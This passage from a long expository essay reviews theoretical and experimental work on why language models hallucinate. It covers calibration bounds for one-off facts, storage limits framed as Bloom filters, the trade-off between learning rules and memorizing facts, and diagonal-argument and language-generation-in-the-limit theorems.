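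In the town, the calibrated model gives each of the 80 birthdays it has learned a probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 residents, it spreads 1% over 365 dates, which is about 0.00274% per date. The threshold is 1/36,400, or about 0.00275%, so all these dates fall just below it and the rule labels them errors. The rule is wrong only for the 20 true dates, which make up 20% of the valid half of the test and so 10% of the whole test. Since 80% of the real notes and 80% of the model's notes are above the threshold, δ is zero. The inequality gives err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 100/36,400 − 0 = 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199, slightly above this bound.

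The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. If the rule wrongly accepts an error, the model must produce it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice its share of the test and explains the factor of 2. Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. A calibrated model produces statements from below the threshold as often as they occur in real text. Few of these can be valid, because at most |*V*| valid statements fall below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors.

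To apply this to arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues had to show that no model can do well when the test involves people who never appear in the training data. A model's output can't depend on a birthday it never saw, so they could treat that birthday as if it were picked at random after training. If the rule accepts more dates for that person, it is less likely to reject the true one but accepts more false ones. These effects cancel out on average, so the rule does no better than a coin toss.

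Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem lowers this minimum by subtracting 2/364, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* and δ, where *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the model's calibration error. With perfect calibration, the minimum is about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million.

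The minimum also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training data mention it. People should get far fewer wrong answers if they ask only about celebrities, and far more if they ask about private citizens. The theorem gives no minimum for the capitals of countries, which all appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

### Why pretraining favours guessing

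A model could avoid these errors by rarely writing about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, but pretraining would penalize it for that. Suppose a cautious model writes about the 20 unknown residents only 1% of the time, so it states about a twentieth as many falsehoods as the calibrated model. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log *p*(*x*), which on new notes is 6.2 for the cautious model and 5.8 for the calibrated one (with natural logarithms). The cautious model does worse because it gives far too little probability to notes about those 20 residents, so further training would make it guess more often.

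Kalai and colleagues make the same point for models in general. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down together can improve a model's predictions. A model that has finished training and is flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore have a small δ. Measurements of GPT-4 fit this. Its answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. But Kalai and Vempala note that their proof uses a different kind of calibration, which is hard to measure in a real model.

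Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem either. Suppose the writers of 30% of the notes say they don't know the resident's birthday. A calibrated model would then write "I don't know" in 30% of its notes about the unknown residents and make up a date in the other 70%. It would be reproducing how often the writers didn't know a birthday, which is unrelated to whether the model has learned it.

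### Models that escape the bound

Some models never make these errors. Kalai and colleagues mention one that always outputs "I don't know" and another that only reproduces texts from an error-free training set. A model that perfectly matched the real distribution of text would also avoid them, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training data.

The first two avoid errors by being miscalibrated. In the town, a model that recites only the 80 birthdays it knows has a δ of 0.2, because all of its notes are above the threshold but only 80% of real ones are. Subtracting δ from the minimum error rate gives zero. Kalai and colleagues accept the implication that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

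A model can be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text and still judge its own knowledge accurately. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" when asked about strangers' birthdays is a bad predictor of what people write, since people who write about a birthday usually know it. But it could still correctly report that any date it named would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The proofs therefore set a minimum error rate only for models that closely imitate their training text, as base models do. Kalai and Vempala say their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model less well calibrated. The size of the reduction depends partly on whether developers reward guessing.

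### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models whose training data they controlled. They started with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. Miao and Kearns varied how often the training records repeated.

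As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, but we would expect one twice as large from a perfectly calibrated model. The smaller increase doesn't contradict the theory, because the models also became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so they use the bound to identify what increases hallucination rather than to calculate by how much.

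They then trained four small transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. These models also hallucinated less when fewer of the biographies appeared only once.

If calibration causes hallucination, making a model less calibrated should reduce it. Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training, and hallucination fell by about 40%.

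In two versions of GPT-2, repeating biographies at the end of training increased hallucination. Repeating them at the start reduced it, but only by 8–10%. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so these results may be a better guide to them than the 40%, though chatbots are much larger. Repeating biographies at both the start and the end had little or no effect in any of the four models. Miscalibration evidently doesn't reduce hallucination automatically. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that a low hallucination rate requires either miscalibration or a low monofact rate.

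Repetition reduced hallucination in T5-Small, but the model's accuracy on direct questions, such as when a given person was born, stayed about the same, while ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote unprompted, so a model can do better on this measure by writing the repeated biographies more often, without learning anything about anyone else. They acknowledge that models may come to favour the repeated facts, and suggest that the method works by making models keep to what they have learned with high confidence. If so, these models resemble the one that only recites, which avoids errors by saying less that is new. Miao and Kearns leave open whether too much repetition would make models worse at learning rules, such as those of arithmetic.

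Work on other simple models supports the link between new statements and false ones. *Innovation* (2026) compared how often such models produced something absent from their training data with how often they hallucinated. In the simplest experiment, the two rates were identical because everything new was false. In another, the rates rose and fell together no matter which of five judges assessed the output, even though the data probably violated the theory's assumptions.

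*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) infers that simple counts in the training data could be used to estimate how often a well-calibrated model hallucinates. Such counts are much less useful for judging a single answer. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested a model with seven billion parameters and found that the model's own probabilities identified hallucinations better than counts of how often the words had appeared in training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the counts for the words in a question scored only about 0.6 when the model had no passage to answer from. When the answer was in a passage, they did not help. These results don't contradict the theory, because word counts only roughly approximate counts of facts and the theory predicts a rate over many statements.

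### Errors with nothing to generalize from

The errors in these proofs are unsupported guesses. People are more tempted to remember "sweet" when they better grasp a list's theme, but knowing more about how people write about birthdays would not have made DeepSeek-V3 any likelier to name 3 July than another date.

The proofs therefore have little bearing on the memory errors that psychologists mostly study, in which people extend a theme or combine real events. People can also make unsupported guesses, but they often abstain, as even Schnider's confabulating patients did when asked about a date long past.

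Generalization contributes to a model's guesses. A model that could only recite its training text would never invent a birthday, because inventing one requires having learned that everyone has a birthday and how people usually state it. Both regularities hold for the stranger too, so the model has not overextended either. Only the date is wrong, because the model has no regularity to use there. This counts against Gary Marcus's view that the fault lies in how neural networks generalize, at least for errors of this kind. Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to any learning method, so a calibrated system that generalized better would make just as many of these errors if it still had no information about the missing facts.

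The inequality also explains why Kalai and colleagues exempt regularities, such as grammar, from their claim that errors are unavoidable. As a model learns to spell, for example, it gets better at telling correct spellings from incorrect ones, so err_iiv, and therefore the minimum error rate, approaches zero. Kalai and Vempala similarly see no statistical reason for a model to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, even if nobody has ever written it down, because the model can learn the rule.

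Even when the minimum is zero, a model can make errors if it is too simple to represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and choose each word based on the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid the error. So this argument gives no reason to think that pattern-based errors are unavoidable, though there may be other reasons.

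Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Titles are largely arbitrary, but most appear many times, on authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other publications. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent such references. Yet models have often done so, and in one case lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research citing cases a chatbot had made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store every title along with everything else it learns.

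## Limited storage: rules against facts

If models invent references because they lack room for every title, they can hallucinate even about facts they have seen. The theorem about one-off birthdays can't explain such errors, because its minimum comes from facts missing from the training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) therefore considers a "closed world", in which the model sees every fact during training and any other plausible statement is false. With unlimited storage, a model could accept exactly the statements it had read and never make a mistake. Guo and Li work out the best a model can do when it can't store every fact.

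### Facts as a membership test

Telling facts from falsehoods in a closed world means checking whether a statement is on a list. Computer scientists call this membership testing, and they often do it with a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. For example, a web browser can use one to check addresses against a list of millions of dangerous sites without storing the list. The filter starts as a row of bits set to 0. Fixed formulas turn each dangerous address into several positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To check a new address, the program works out its positions and looks at those bits. If any bit is 0, the address is not on the list. If all are 1, the program treats the address as dangerous, though other addresses may have set those bits.

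A Bloom filter therefore never misses a dangerous site but sometimes blocks a harmless one. A longer row of bits makes these false alarms rarer. When the number of possible addresses is very large, even the best filter that never misses a listed address needs log₂(1/β) bits per listed address, where β is the share of harmless sites it blocks. Blocking 1% of harmless sites requires about 6.6 bits per listed address, and each halving of that share requires one more bit.

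Guo and Li treat a language model as a filter whose list is the set of facts. They assume that the facts are arbitrary and make up a vanishingly small share of all plausible statements. If the model accepts a share α of the facts and a share β of the falsehoods, it must store at least this many bits per fact:

α log₂(α/β) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/(1 − β))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's answers about facts differ from its answers about falsehoods. If β is 1%, a model that accepts every fact needs 6.6 bits per fact, the same as a filter. It needs 5.5 bits if it accepts 90% of the facts and 2.3 if it accepts half. Forgetting therefore saves storage, but it can't eliminate false acceptances, because the storage needed per fact grows without limit as β approaches zero, even for a model that accepts only a few of the facts. Guo and Li conclude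 that there is no "reverse Bloom filter", which would forget some facts but never accept a falsehood.

The reason is that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. Ruling out 99% of the alternatives to a fact takes fewer than seven bits, but ruling out all of them takes far more, because it means singling out one statement from a practically endless number. Rate-distortion theory, as Nagy and colleagues applied it to human memory, does not determine whether a memory short of space should leave gaps or fill them with falsehoods. Guo and Li's version counts the two errors separately, and in their setting no memory within the storage limit can avoid falsehoods by leaving gaps.

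Guo and Li show that a model with limited storage does best by using only two scores, even if it could give intermediate scores to statements it was unsure about. This holds if the penalty is −ln *x* for giving a fact the score *x* and −ln(1 − *x*) for giving a falsehood that score. The best model gives every fact the same score, gives a share *q* of the falsehoods that score too, and gives the rest zero. Its storage alone determines *q*, which is 5% at 4.3 bits per fact. No threshold can separate the facts from the falsehoods that share their score.

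The right value for the shared score depends on how common falsehoods are. In Guo and Li's experiments, each round of training contained as many falsehoods as facts. If a model accepts every fact and 5% of the falsehoods in such a mix, about 95% of what it accepts is true, so a score of 0.95 is well calibrated. But false birthdays outnumber true ones by 364 to 1. At the same acceptance rates, only about 5% of the accepted dates would be true, and a calibrated model would give all of them a low score. Limited storage makes some falsehoods indistinguishable from facts, but it doesn't force a model to be confident about either.

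### Random strings and real ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a neural network learns. They scored most false strings near zero but scored some as high as real ones. The models used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made.

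When Guo and Li put more weight on recognizing the real strings, the models accepted more of them but also many more false ones. The extra weight also reduced how much the models stored. When real strings made up 3% of all possible strings, quadrupling the weight cut the stored information from 1.95 to 1.66 bits per string. In an ideal memory, that loss would raise the share of false strings accepted from about 26% to about 32%. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasize rejecting falsehoods during training.

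Guo and Li also trained Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, to recognize 10,000 items, which were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs (book identification numbers) in others. To make false ISBNs, they kept the first four digits of real ones, randomized the next eight and computed a valid check digit. The model again gave some false numbers the same high scores as real ones, and across twelve runs it used 14–22% more information than the minimum. Its earlier training on ordinary text made it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. In one run it stored about 3.44 bits per ISBN, and even an ideal memory of that size would accept about 9% of the false ones.

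The models in these experiments only had to judge whether a string or number was real. The results confirm the predicted confusion, but we can't use them to estimate how often a shortage of storage makes a chatbot invent a book.

### The price of a birthday

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a simpler form of the same limit. (Anxin Guo is an author of both papers.) In a closed world of arbitrary facts,

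β ≥ exp(−(*R* + *h*(α))/α)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- β is the false-positive rate, the share of false statements that the model accepts.
- α is recall, the share of facts that it accepts.
- *R* is the most information per fact that the model's scores can carry about which statements are true. The unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.
- *h*(α) is −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α), the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability α. It is zero when α is 1 and never more than 0.69.

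With perfect recall, the bound becomes β ≥ e^(−*R*). For example, a model that stores 3 nats (4.3 bits) about each person's birthday and accepts every true birthday must also accept at least e^(−3), or about 5%, of the false dates. That is roughly 18 of the 364 false dates for each person.

One way to use 3 nats is to divide the year into 20 periods of about 18 days and store which one contains the birthday. A model that stores only "early July" must accept every date in early July to be sure of accepting the right one. To accept fewer than one false date per person, it needs ln 364, or about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits), which is the amount needed to store the date itself.

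These figures are illustrative, because the bound holds only in the limit where facts are a vanishingly small share of plausible statements, and one date in 365 is not quite that rare. Xu and colleagues also derive a version for finite cases, which gives about 17 false dates at 3 nats and zero at ln 365 nats, again about 5.9.

Even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, a model that has to name a date would usually be wrong. Five percent of a year is about 18 days, and if 18 dates look equally good to the model and only one is right, it will be wrong 17 times out of 18. It could avoid a false statement by answering "early July" instead.

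The model could also accept fewer true birthdays. If α is 0.5, the bound at 3 nats falls to about 0.06%, or less than one false date per person. The model could achieve this by storing about half of the birthdays exactly, at 5.9 nats each, and nothing about the rest. As long as it can tell which ones it has stored, it can answer correctly about those people and say "I don't know" about everyone else. Guo and Li's argument rules out this kind of memory, a reverse Bloom filter, only when the number of alternatives grows without limit, and a birthday has only 364 alternatives.

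### Rules and facts in one store

Guo and Li's closed world contains no rules, so nothing in it competes with the facts for space. Xu and colleagues add rules, such as that the mother of a person's father is that person's grandmother. A model that has learned this rule can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother if it knows that Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. It still has to store who Alice's father is, because no rule supplies that.

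Xu and colleagues prove that the information a model keeps from its training data is the sum of three parts:

- what it knows about the rules
- what it knows about the arbitrary facts, given the rules
- a record of which examples it happened to see, which adds nothing to its knowledge of the world

If the total can't exceed a capacity *C*, each part limits the others. For a model that accepts all *n* arbitrary facts, when these are a tiny share of plausible statements,

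*C*_rule + *C*_seen + *n* ln(1/β) ≤ *C*

Here *C*_rule is the minimum information the model needs to identify the rules as reliably as it does. *C*_seen is the minimum information it must store about which examples it saw, given how much better it does on those than on new ones.

Suppose a model has a capacity of 4,000 nats, must accept 1,000 arbitrary facts and keeps no record of which examples it saw. With no rules to learn, it has 4 nats for each fact and accepts at least 2% of falsehoods. If rules take up 1,000 nats, 3 remain for each fact and the minimum rises to 5%. If they take up 2,000, 2 remain and the minimum is 14%.

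Generalization can both use up and free a model's limited storage. Learning rules takes up space, but a model that does as well on new examples as on old ones doesn't need to record which examples it saw, and this leaves more room for facts. Rules can also save space overall, since a model that hasn't learned that a grandmother is a parent's mother would have to store everyone's grandmother separately.

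The inequality doesn't determine how training divides storage between rules and facts. Guo and Li argue that models usually learn rules first because a rule improves predictions of much more text than an arbitrary fact does. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues on 400,000 invented profiles. When asked about people who appeared four times in training, a model with about 253 million parameters answered correctly about 40% of the time, while a model with 7.2 million made up almost all of its answers. The smaller model still wrote grammatical text, so it had learned the language but not these facts.

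Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that when facts compete for limited storage, a model can learn almost none of them. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture of 20% invented biographies and 80% web text. It saw each biography about 3,000 times but recalled almost nothing from them. When they raised the share of biographies above 30%, recall began to improve steadily. When they instead kept the mixture fixed and made the model larger, recall stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%.

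Gu and colleagues explain these jumps by how a model best divides its limited capacity. If using another bit for web text improves its predictions more than using that bit for biographies, the model does best by giving biographies no capacity. Training on only a random subset of the biographies helped the model memorize more of them, because each one then appeared more often and storing it improved predictions more. Web text contains facts as well as rules, so this experiment doesn't isolate a conflict between the two.

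Xu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of limited storage with an invented network of entities and relations that combine as family ties do. They trained small transformers, with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, on 24,704 arbitrary facts and an equal number of facts that follow from them by rules. The network had 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. The researchers then set the threshold for accepting a statement low enough that every true statement passed, and counted how many false versions of the arbitrary facts also passed. At a given model size, more rules led to more false positives. Larger models produced fewer, and with enough parameters the number fell to zero.

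A second experiment varied the share of training examples that followed from the rules, while keeping the rules and arbitrary facts the same. Small and medium-sized models generally had the fewest false positives when this share was intermediate. Larger models were less sensitive to it.

More rules may also have led to more errors because the model had fewer examples of each rule. The total number of training examples stayed the same, so each rule had about 1,500 examples when there were 16 rules, but only about four when there were 6,400. A model that had learned the rules badly would give low scores to some true conclusions, especially ones it had not seen in training. The threshold has to accept those conclusions too, so it would fall and let in more falsehoods about arbitrary facts, even if the model had stored those facts equally well. The results are consistent with rules and facts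 competing for storage, but Xu and colleagues call them qualitative evidence and acknowledge that they did not measure how much information went to each.

The paper also lists limits of the theory. It assumes that the true facts are a uniformly random selection and that arbitrary facts are independent of the rules, and the inequality for rules and facts requires perfect recall. The theory gives minimum requirements, which real models may not be able to reach. It also measures hallucination by how many false statements pass a threshold, so its connection to what chatbots write is still unclear.

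*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives reasons to think that one network can both learn a rule and memorize facts. In the model, most training examples follow a rule and the rest have random labels, which stand for arbitrary facts. The training data doesn't mark which are which. For a learner that only needs the rule, the random labels are noise, like the noise that harmed the "student" in Sun and colleagues' simulation.

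With enough spare capacity, even fairly simple learners can memorize the random labels and also apply the rule to new cases. But the settings that give the best predictions on new cases often make the learner forget some of the labels. Farné and colleagues found that this trade-off depends on how the learner represents its inputs. In a test with images, deeper networks that learned their own representations kept the facts and generalized better than learners with fixed ones. So part of the conflict comes from how a system uses its capacity, and better designs can reduce it.

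### How much a model can store

Xu and colleagues' inequality comes closer than the other results to formalizing the claim that confabulation results from generalization. It shows that learning rules can leave too little room for facts, and that a model must then accept some falsehoods if it is to accept every fact. But a developer can relieve this shortage by adding storage, so whether the errors are avoidable in practice depends on how much a model can hold.

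*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. As the amount of data increased, the information stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits were not used for storage.

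Other estimates are lower. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, which lets models run on cheaper hardware, reduced the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Guo and Li's small transformers also stored about 2 bits per parameter.

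A model can store far less than its capacity. Guo and Li trained only small sets of parameters added to Qwen3.5-2B, called LoRA adapters, which stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter on a similar model stored 2.00 bits per parameter when it learned random sequences. The task or the training, rather than capacity, therefore probably limited how much Guo and Li's adapters stored.

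At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Much of that text is predictable, so the comparison exaggerates the shortage, but the model clearly can't store all of it.

This shortage may be one reason why models generalize at all. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full and only then became better at predicting new text. One theory they mention is that a model that can't store examples separately must learn what they have in common. If so, limited storage both encourages generalization and causes confabulation, and the two would be linked even if neither caused the other.

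Larger models recall more obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, about facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. This fit is probably exaggerated, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Newer models were not significantly better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. This would fit with better methods being able to compress skills but not arbitrary facts.

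Storing arbitrary facts takes many parameters, but not impossibly many. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data. The birthdays of eight billion people, at 8.5 bits each, come to 68 billion bits. A model that stored 2 bits per parameter could hold them in 34 billion parameters, not counting the storage needed to tell apart people with the same name. A developer could also put the birthdays in a database for the model to search, which would use almost none of its parameters.

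To store birthdays that densely in its parameters, though, a model would have to be trained on each one about 1,000 times. Most birthdays never appear in training data, so a developer would run out of birthdays to train on long before the model ran out of storage.

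## Theorems that say hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that even a model with unlimited storage and training data must get some questions wrong, although it would never need to guess a birthday it had read. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible", but the argument establishes much less than this conclusion suggests.

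### Correct answers that contradict every model

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions, both of which can be infinite. The list of models can include every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. All current models do. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model.

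Suppose the answer to every question is a whole number. Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Adding 1 each time is enough:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 0 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 2 | **9** | 7 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 1 | **3** |
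| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Model 3 is right about question 1 but wrong about question 3. No later model can match the bottom row either. Model 50, for example, is wrong about question 50 whatever it answers.

A small change to the correct answers makes every model wrong infinitely often. If the correct answer to question n is one more than the largest answer that models 1 to n give to it, the bottom row becomes 5, 10, 8. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onwards, and so on. Adding a second model to check the first one's answers would not help, because the two together are also a program on the list.

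Unlike real facts, these correct answers depend on what the models answer. Kalai's date of birth is the same whatever date DeepSeek-V3 gives. The theorem shows that every model on the list would make errors on some set of correct answers, but not that every model would make errors on the actual facts. It matters mainly to someone who wants a model that could learn any computable rule.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a version that doesn't depend on contrived answers. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If a language model were wrong about only a finite number of programs, someone could add a table of corrections and have a method that was always right, which Turing showed is impossible. So any model that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin and colleagues point out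 that people do ask such questions, for example whether a loop will end. But a model could avoid ever being wrong by running the program for a while, answering "yes" if it stops, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

Xu and colleagues also define hallucination more broadly than most people would, as any output other than the one correct answer. One of their examples of a task that current models can't do is listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 1,024 such strings for *n* = 10 and over 10³⁰ for *n* = 100, so no model could finish the longer list. Their definition counts the unfinished list as a hallucination, even though it isn't a false statement. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the proof to models that choose their answers at random. It gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate, a request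 that the model can't fulfill but could answer truthfully by saying so.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Even infinitely many errors can be too rare to matter. The second version of the proof allows model 21 to answer the first 20 questions correctly and all the others wrongly. If half of the questions people ask are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3 and so on, the model will be wrong about once in a million questions.

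Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a learner with enough training examples can make its chance of error as small as anyone likes. This holds whatever the correct answers are and whichever questions people tend to ask, as long as the examples have acceptable answers and come from the same mix of questions that people will ask later. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any practical problem with hallucination must come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit that the diagonal argument establishes.

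Their proof uses an algorithm called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in its training data along with the answer and returns a blank for any other question. With enough examples, it has stored nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. But to guarantee a low error rate without knowing which questions are common, it needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For example, an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this growth without making assumptions about the truth. If a learner has too few examples, some set of correct answers and some mix of questions will make it wrong at least half the time on average.

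The diagonal argument therefore supports only the weakest meaning of "unavoidable", that every model will give a false answer to some question. It sets no minimum error rate. But Suzuki and colleagues don't show that a model that generalizes can reach a low rate, because the Rote Memorizer they use in their proof doesn't generalize at all. They expect guarantees for realistic amounts of data to depend on the regularities of real language.

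The theorem also counts the Rote Memorizer's blanks as errors. But a blank is not a false statement, and the stored answers are all acceptable, so this algorithm never confabulates in the ordinary sense, however little data it has.

### New statements without knowing the rule

Xu and colleagues require a model to reproduce the truth exactly. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this is a much stronger requirement than producing valid statements, so it is much easier to prove that no model can meet it. They build on *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which studies a game in which the player only has to produce valid statements it has not seen.

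In this game, a "language" is any infinite set of valid statements, which can be sentences or just numbers. An adversary secretly picks one language from a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates. It then reveals the language's members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a member that the adversary has not yet revealed. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are right. The generator wins if it makes only a finite number of mistakes.

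Mark Gold had studied a harder version in 1967, in which the player must name the language, and proved that the player often can't win. For example, suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer n, the set of integers from n up. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the player guesses "everything from 0 up". Then it reveals −1 and resumes counting upwards until the player guesses "everything from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the player never makes the next guess in this series, the adversary counts upwards forever, and that guess is the right answer. If the player always makes it, the adversary ends up revealing every integer, so the right answer is the set of all integers and the player has been wrong infinitely often.

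Generating is easy here, because a number larger than any revealed so far is always valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win with any list of candidates. After *t* examples, their generator looks at the first *t* candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples. Of the rest, it keeps each language that lies inside every remaining language before it on the list. It then outputs a new member of the last language it kept.

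This works because the adversary must eventually reveal every member of the true language. If an earlier candidate lacks one of those members, the generator discards it when that member is revealed. Once all such candidates are gone, the generator always keeps the true language when it reaches it on the list. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that every language it keeps after that is a subset of the true one, so its outputs are valid. The generator never detects that it has reached this stage. Yet it produces new statements forever with only finitely many mistakes, so generalization does not always require continual error.

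### The conflict between validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator succeeds by restricting its output. Suppose the language is either the multiples of 3 or the multiples of 12, and the adversary has revealed 12, 24 and 36, which fit both. A generator that outputs only multiples of 12, such as 48, is right in either case, but it leaves out three quarters of the language if the language is the multiples of 3. Allowing it to output any multiple of 3 would cover the whole language in either case, but if the language is the multiples of 12, three quarters of the numbers it could output, such as 39 and 51, would be wrong.

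Further examples can correct a generator that is too cautious, but not one that is too broad. If the rule is "multiples of 3", the adversary must eventually reveal a number such as 15, and the cautious generator can then widen its range. If the rule is "multiples of 12", every example will also be a multiple of 3, so the broad generator will never see evidence that some of its outputs are invalid. With two candidate rules, or any finite list of them, a generator can start cautiously and eventually have both validity and breadth.

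With the infinite list of starting points, the generator can never resolve the conflict. Suppose the lowest number revealed so far is −5. If the language has no lowest number, a generator that sticks to numbers from −5 up leaves out infinitely many valid ones. If the language starts at −5, a generator that includes lower numbers produces invalid ones. Waiting doesn't help, because whenever the generator settles on the numbers from the current lowest up, the adversary can reveal a lower one.

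Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every list of candidates on which the player can't win Gold's version of the game. Most lists of interest are of this kind. Their proof covers any generator that produces text one piece at a time, as language models do. The conflict remains even if the generator is allowed to leave out a finite number of valid statements, as long as its range eventually stops changing. They credit Charikar and Pabbaraju, who also studied the question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), with finding a list for which no generator of any kind can have both validity and breadth.

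This result supports the claim that developers can remove errors only by giving up something else, in this case breadth. Unlike the statistical bound on pretraining, it also gives a reason to expect pattern-based errors. For example, a generator that has settled on "multiples of 3" uses the same rule to produce 48 and 51, and if the true rule is "multiples of 12", only 51 is wrong. But the theorem concerns only what a generator can output, so it can't show that language models produce true and false statements by the same process.

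The theorem doesn't show that the loss of breadth must be large, either. A generator that left out one valid statement in a billion would lack breadth in this strict sense, though few users would notice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar loss in people who join a new community. Newcomers first say things that other members would not, then learn the local usage, and later use a shrinking range of expressions.

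### Allowing a fixed rate of hallucination

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) changes the rules of the game so that the generator can make mistakes forever, as long as their long-run share of its outputs stays within a given limit. Even a limit of zero allows infinitely many mistakes. For example, a generator that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million outputs, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

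They prove that for any error rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection of languages for which some generator can achieve that rate but none can guarantee a lower one. For some other collections, no generator can guarantee even one correct output. Birthdays are a simple example if there are infinitely many people and any combination of dates is possible. Whatever date the generator gives for someone, the adversary can reveal a different one.

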